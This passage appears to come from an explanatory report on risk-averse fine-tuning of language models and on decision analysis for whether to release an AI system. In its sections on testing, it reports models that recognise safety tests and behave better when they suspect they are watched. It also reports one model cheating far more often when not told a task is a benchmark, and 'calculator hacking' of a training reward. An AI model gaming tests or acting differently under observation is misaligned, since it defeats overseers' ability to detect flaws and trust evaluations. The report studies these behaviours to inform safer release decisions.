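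An eighth defence, Antibody, begins with longer and different safety training. Models defended with it gave fewer flagged answers than models trained with the chance constraint in eight of the nine cases. Entesari and Fazlyab also applied their chance constraint to models that had received Antibody's safety training. For the smallest model, the flagged share rose from 20 percent to between 35 and 38 percent, so the constraint did not preserve the extra safety. They suggest that the probability of a fixed set of safe answers does not fully measure a model's safety, and that the safer models may need a tighter threshold.

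The method roughly doubles the time each training step takes. A faster version had similar accuracy, but on the maths task 38 percent of its answers to harmful prompts were flagged, compared with 30 percent for the full method.

### Training on the worst answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple way to use CVaR. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes a batch of answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The paper's version uses the whole batch at first, so the model can learn from good answers, then gradually drops the best ones. With a batch of 100 and a risk level of 20 percent, training ends up using only the 20 lowest-scoring answers.

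They tested it by having GPT-2, a small model from 2019, complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The model became slightly worse at predicting normal text. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, showed a smaller gain in a single run, from −1.51 to −1.11.

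A developer who uses this method has to choose the risk level before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that lets the user choose it afterwards. If *s* is the share of worst answers that counts, the training objective is

max over π of { E_s E_x [ CVaR_s(G(x, y)) ] },

where *x* is a prompt and *y* is an answer from the model π when its setting is *s*. *G* is the answer's score minus a penalty for departing too far from the original model, and the averages E_s and E_x cover the risk levels and the prompts. High scores are good here, so CVaR is the average of the lowest ones. Training uses five risk levels from 10 to 90 percent. A small added network converts the chosen level into adjustments to the model's weights, and another estimates the score below which an answer counts as one of the worst.

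Liu and colleagues tested models with 70 million, 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table gives safety scores for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, on prompts that can provoke harmful answers. Higher scores mean safer answers. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 answers and averaged the scores of the worst 20 or 80 percent.

| Training | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
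| Original model | −2.70 | −2.26 |
| Chaudhary's method, risk level 90% | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Chaudhary's method, risk level 10% | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| Chaudhary's method, separate model for each column | 8.63 | 9.42 |
| One adjustable model | 8.68 | 9.44 |

Training at a risk level of 90 percent is close to training on the average. It scored nearly as well as the other methods on the worst 80 percent of answers, but much lower on the worst 20 percent. Training for the worst tenth did better on both measures, so in this test the extra caution did not reduce average safety.

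When the smallest model wrote positive film reviews, however, training for the worst tenth instead of the worst 90 percent raised the score for the worst fifth of reviews from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score for the worst four-fifths from 0.89 to 0.79. The results varied considerably between runs.

The adjustable model is about as safe as the separate models, and a developer needs only one. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, training took 25 percent longer than for a single fixed risk level, and the number of parameters grew by less than 1 percent. Describing the desired risk level in the prompt, without any training, worked much less well. On Llama, the worst fifth of answers scored only 1.10.

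Liu and colleagues give no rule for choosing the risk level. They warn that someone could use this setting to make a model less cautious, and recommend that developers restrict it to a tested range in fields such as medicine and law.

### Rare failures, new prompts and agents

These methods deal with failures that are common compared with those in a reactor study. Liu and colleagues sample 32 answers per prompt during training. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 times, only about one batch in 300 will include a disastrous answer. Even if the worst tenth of answers could be calculated exactly, disastrous ones would make up only a thousandth of it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by training a second model to produce bad outputs more often, which gives the first more of them to learn from.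 The method resembles importance sampling, and it can likewise miss any kind of failure that the second model does not produce.

After training a model, a developer can use held-out examples to test whether it stays within a limit on harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes an algorithm that runs such a test and returns a model only if it shows with high confidence that average harm is below the limit. A similar test could check the share of answers that get worse. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 60 examples without a failure to support a limit of 5 percent, and about 30,000 to support a limit of one in 10,000.

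Users may send a popular model billions of prompts, far more than any developer can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then project how the highest of these probabilities will grow as the number of prompts increases. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. But neither a forecast nor a limit in training covers a new kind of prompt, such as a trick invented after the developer collected the examples.

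Flaws in the harm score also carry over into the trained model. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the answer with the highest safety score is a refusal to help a user poison their boss, but it includes advice to discuss "the implications of his decision" with the boss. Liu and colleagues also had a different AI model judge the answers, to check that the gains did not depend on one scoring model. Its judgments broadly supported the results, but it could share some of the first model's flaws, and no people rated the answers.

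Agents that carry out long tasks need a limit on the whole task as well as on each step, because small risks add up over many steps. Tetteh and Fleming measured safety violations over whole runs, although only for simulated robots. When they tightened the limits on a course crowded with hazards, the robots almost stopped reaching their goals before violations in the worst tenth of runs fell to the allowed level. In two running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth within the allowed level while the robots still performed well. Tetteh and Fleming argue that a limit of this kind works only if the system can reliably find behaviour that is both safe and successful. Such behaviour was common in the running tasks and rare on the crowded course.

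## How would a decision to release an AI system be worked out?

Limits in training can make a severe flaw less likely but cannot rule one out, so a developer must still decide whether to release a finished AI system. The example in this section uses decision analysis to work through that choice, and all its numbers are invented.

Releasing the system would bring benefits worth 100 units, and holding it back is worth 0. There is a 5 percent chance that the system has a severe flaw, such as a readiness to help with serious cyber attacks. If the developer releases a flawed system, the flaw causes 1,000 units of harm. Immediate release is therefore worth

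100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

on average, which is better than holding back. It would stay better as long as the chance of a flaw was below 10 percent.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the developer can run a test that catches 80 percent of flawed systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. The developer will release the system only if it passes.

| System | Test result | Probability | Decision | Value |
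|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% | Release | 100 |
| Sound | False alarm | 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% | Hold back | 0 |
| Flawed | Flaw missed | 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% | Release | −900 |
| Flawed | Flaw caught | 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% | Hold back | 0 |

The average is 0.855 × 100 − 0.01 × 900 = 76.5, so the test is worth 26.5 units (its value of information). A perfect test would be worth 45. About 70 percent of alarms are false, but the developer should still act on them, because releasing the system after an alarm would lose 196 units on average.

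Now suppose the system recognises the test and behaves better than it would in use, so that the test catches only 20 percent of flaws. The chance of a flaw after an alarm is then 9.5 percent, just below the break-even point of 10 percent. Release is the better choice whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision.

A developer who did not know about the drop would do slightly worse than with no test. They would keep acting on the alarms, expecting 76.5 units but getting 49.5. After a pass, they would estimate the chance of a flaw at 1.2 percent when it was really 4.5 percent.

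A smaller drop in the detection rate, from 80 percent of flaws to 40, still cuts the test's value by about two-thirds, from 26.5 units to 8.5.

### How often do models suspect a test?

Anthropic looks for signs that its models suspect they are being tested, both inside the models and in what they write. *System cards*, the reports that developers publish with new models, now include the results. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can convert the 43 percent into a detection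 rate like those in the example.

How often a model says it suspects a test can follow a different trend. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found such statements in 16 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or may only mention it less often. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

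Two recent experiments measured the effect on behaviour, with different results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the researcher gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The researcher calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds, a developer who ran the test 40 times with that sentence in the prompt would still probably see Fable 5.2 cheat at least once, but would greatly underestimate how often it cheats elsewhere.

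*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the other direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A gap like this produces false alarms instead of missed flaws. If the test in the example gave false alarms for 30 percent of sound systems, its value would fall from 26.5 units to 7.5.

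Developers can make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in the replies and compared the counts with the misbehaviour seen after release. In these simulations, the new models suspected they were being tested about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

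When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But the simulation's forecasts of the rates for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools the model could use. The whole project analysed about 1.3 million conversations, so a disastrous answer that occurs once in ten million would probably not have appeared.

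### Releasing in stages

The developer could also let a tenth of the users have the system first. If a flaw comes to light, the developer withdraws the system, which is a form of recourse. Suppose that this first stage reveals a flaw with probability 0.6, produces no false alarms, and brings a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of any harm. The plan is then worth

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × [0.6 × (10 − 100) + 0.4 × (100 − 1,000)] = 74.3,

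almost as much as the plan with the good test. Using the test first, and releasing in stages only if the system passes, is worth 81.4.

Companies already use versions of this. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and computer security. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. This limits who can use the riskier version, but it does not commit Anthropic to releasing that version more widely later.

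The first stage of a release can be limited to the company's own staff. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks. It then rebuilt the safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions and turned the failures into new tests. It found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.

### Adding a limit on the worst outcome

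Suppose a regulator or the developer's own board imposes a chance constraint requiring that the probability of fully releasing a flawed system be at most 1 percent.

| Plan | Expected value | Chance of fully releasing a flawed system | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 50 | 5% | No |
| Test | 76.5 | 1% | Yes |
| Release in stages | 74.3 | 2% | No |
| Test, then release in stages | 81.4 | 0.4% | Yes |
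| Hold back | 0 | 0% | Yes |

The combined plan is the best on average and is well within the limit. The 0.4 percent figure (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.4) assumes that the first stage is as likely to reveal a flaw that the test missed as any other flaw. That may be wrong if the test and the first stage miss a flaw for the same reason. For example, a system that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being watched could pass the test and also behave well during a closely monitored first stage. If the first stage revealed none of the flaws that the test missed, the chance would be 1 percent, the same as with the test alone.

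If the system recognises the test and detection falls to 20 percent, the combined plan exceeds the limit, at 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.6 percent. The first stage would have to reveal 75 percent of flaws to bring the figure back to 1 percent.

### What the answer depends on

The least certain input is the 5 percent chance of a flaw. If the chance is 6 percent, the test alone no longer meets the limit. If it is below about 1.4 percent, immediate release is better than testing, because false alarms would cause a greater expected loss than the test would prevent. No record of past releases is long enough to tell these values apart. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected is "very unlikely". One reader might take that to mean 5 percent and choose the test in this example, while another might take it to mean 0.5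 percent and choose immediate release.

Staging also works only if the harm is reversible or at least limited. Suppose instead that a flaw does its full 1,000 units of harm as soon as anyone uses the system, for example because a user obtains weapon instructions that nobody can take back. Releasing in stages is then worth 47.3, slightly less than immediate release, because the developer withdraws the system only after the damage is done. Anthropic's report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

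The decision depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. If the harm counted as a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the plan with the test alone would lose 13.5 units on average, and the developer should not release the system if no better plan is available. The combined plan would still be worth 40 units. If people cannot agree on how many units the harm should count for, the developer can still apply the 1 percent limit, although it ignores the size of the harm.

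The calculation also depends on whose gains and losses it includes. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, show that users can gain from an AI system while the organisation that deploys it loses. In their invented example, a clinic uses AI to help read scans for cancer, which raises the value of its diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale. But when the AI causes a doctor to miss a cancer, a review will probably discover this and a lawsuit may follow, whereas hardly anyone notices when the AI finds a cancer the doctor would have missed. Including these effects reduces the clinic's own expected result to 0.15, so it would do better without the AI.

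Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi service, is a real example. A report in September 2023 found that its cars in San Francisco caused 94 percent fewer accidents than human-driven taxis providing a similar service. About a week later, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person about 20 feet. California withdrew the cars' licence, and General Motors took them off the road everywhere. An AI developer that fears a similar response may be too cautious, but it may be too bold if other people bear most of the harm.

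The value of holding back depends on what competitors do. The example sets it at 0, but if a rival would then release a less safe system that does 60 units of harm on average, holding back is worth −60. Immediate release is the better choice if the chance of a flaw is below 16 percent, rather than below 10. Any developer can make this argument, even one whose rivals are more careful than it thinks. Limiting each developer's risk also does not cap the combined risk, just as separate limits for each plant did not protect the cooling company as a whole.

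Some safety policies already take rivals' actions into account. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha considers this the kind of transparent, conditional rule the field needs, but points out that it loosens a commitment and does nothing to reduce the harm.

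### Plans that work under many assumptions

Robust decision making is a method for cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities. Analysts calculate how each of several candidate plans would perform under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for a plan that performs acceptably under most of them, find the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it. In robust optimisation, by contrast, analysts judge each plan only by its worst case.

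Four sets of assumptions are enough to show how this works in the release example.

| Plan | Flaw 1% likely | Flaw 5% likely | Flaw 20% likely | Flaw 20% likely, test catches only 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 90 | 50 | −100 | −100 |
| Test | 87.3 | 76.5 | 36 | −72 |
| Release in stages | 94.9 | 74.3 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Test, then release in stages | 88.3 | 81.4 | 55.4 | 5.8 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

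The combined plan is at most 6.6 units below the best plan in any column. Releasing in stages without the test can be 58 units below the best plan, and holding back can be 95 below. Two people who disagree about whether the chance of a flaw is 1 percent or 20 percent could therefore both accept the combined plan. The plan is weakest in the last column, where it would become worse than holding back if the harm exceeded about 1,080 units. The developer would learn from this that the test's detection rate deserves more study.

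The method still requires judgement about which assumptions to include. Someone who left out the two right-hand columns could make a good case for skipping the test.

Mengesha argues for applying this way of thinking to AI policy, because plans based on a single forecast tend to fail when the forecast is wrong, or to stall when people cannot agree on a forecast. The paper proposes a public registry of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in each scenario, what would trigger the action, and what resources they would commit. The registry would be used to find gaps and conflicts between the plans. The paper does not recommend a particular release plan.

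### How developers decide now

Developers currently rely mainly on capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

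Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Three weeks later, Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) explains that the model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

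Outside evaluators also give their findings in words. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

The case for capability thresholds is that people can measure them and agree on them beforehand. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) want a threshold to be convenient to measure, closely connected to a specific threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. They prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds mainly because disputes do less damage while people are designing a test than after the results are in. A developer under commercial pressure could easily lower a risk estimate from 5 percent to 1 percent, but would find it harder to deny that a model had completed a task.

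A calculation is useful because a capability threshold leaves out much of what matters to the decision. A threshold leads to the same decision whether release is worth 100 units or 10, and it does not show how much risk remains after safeguards or how much a better test would be worth. In the example, if staging is not an option, restoring the detection rate from 20 to 80 percent is worth 26.5 units to a developer whose system recognises the test.

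A developer can use both risk estimates and capability thresholds. Gekker and colleagues accept that risk estimates can help set a threshold, and they want test designers to start with the decision the test will inform. The developer could calculate which capabilities would make release too risky under each set of safeguards, publish the resulting thresholds, and follow them without redoing the calculation for each new model.

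### Formal rules for release and delegation

Williams and colleagues forecast how often a model will misbehave and checked those forecasts against real use, but they leave the release decision to people. Other researchers have published complete decision rules and tested them on invented or historical data.

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes a rule much like the 1 percent limit. A computer simulates each way of using an AI system many times and rules out any option whose probability of an unacceptable outcome, or whose conditional value-at-risk (CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases), is above a set limit. It then compares the expected results of the remaining options. The CVaR limit can change the decision. In the release example, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases is 900 units with the test alone and 414 with the combined plan. A CVaR limit of 500 would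 therefore rule out the test alone, even though it meets the 1 percent limit.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a rule for when a company should try an AI system on a small scale and when it should expand its use. The company should pay for a pilot if the information it is likely to produce is worth more than the pilot costs, or if there is another stated reason to run one. To expand, the company must show separately that the remaining risk is acceptable and that the system brings a net benefit, so a large benefit cannot make up for too much risk.

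One of Srivastava's invented cases shows why success in a pilot may not carry over to full use. An AI system handles customers' refunds, and 1 percent of its actions are unsafe and cost $200 each. The company will accept losses of $300,000 a year. In a pilot with 300 refunds a day, the losses would be $219,000 a year even with no checking. At 1,644 refunds a day they would be $1.2 million, so the company would have to stop 75 percent of the unsafe actions. Its staff can review 600 refunds a day and catch 85 percent of the unsafe ones among them. They could check every refund in the pilot, but at the larger volume they would stop only 31 percent of unsafe actions. With the same staff, the company could expand to about 920 refunds a day and keep its losses within the limit.

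Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, deals with how much authority to give an AI system after its release. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a method it already trusts:

action = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (trusted recommendation).

The weight α rises or falls as evidence about the AI's reliability comes in, and the AI's stated confidence has little effect on it. Dixon compared this rule with five simpler ones on synthetic data and also replayed historical market data. The rule scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that immediately moved back towards the trusted method did better.
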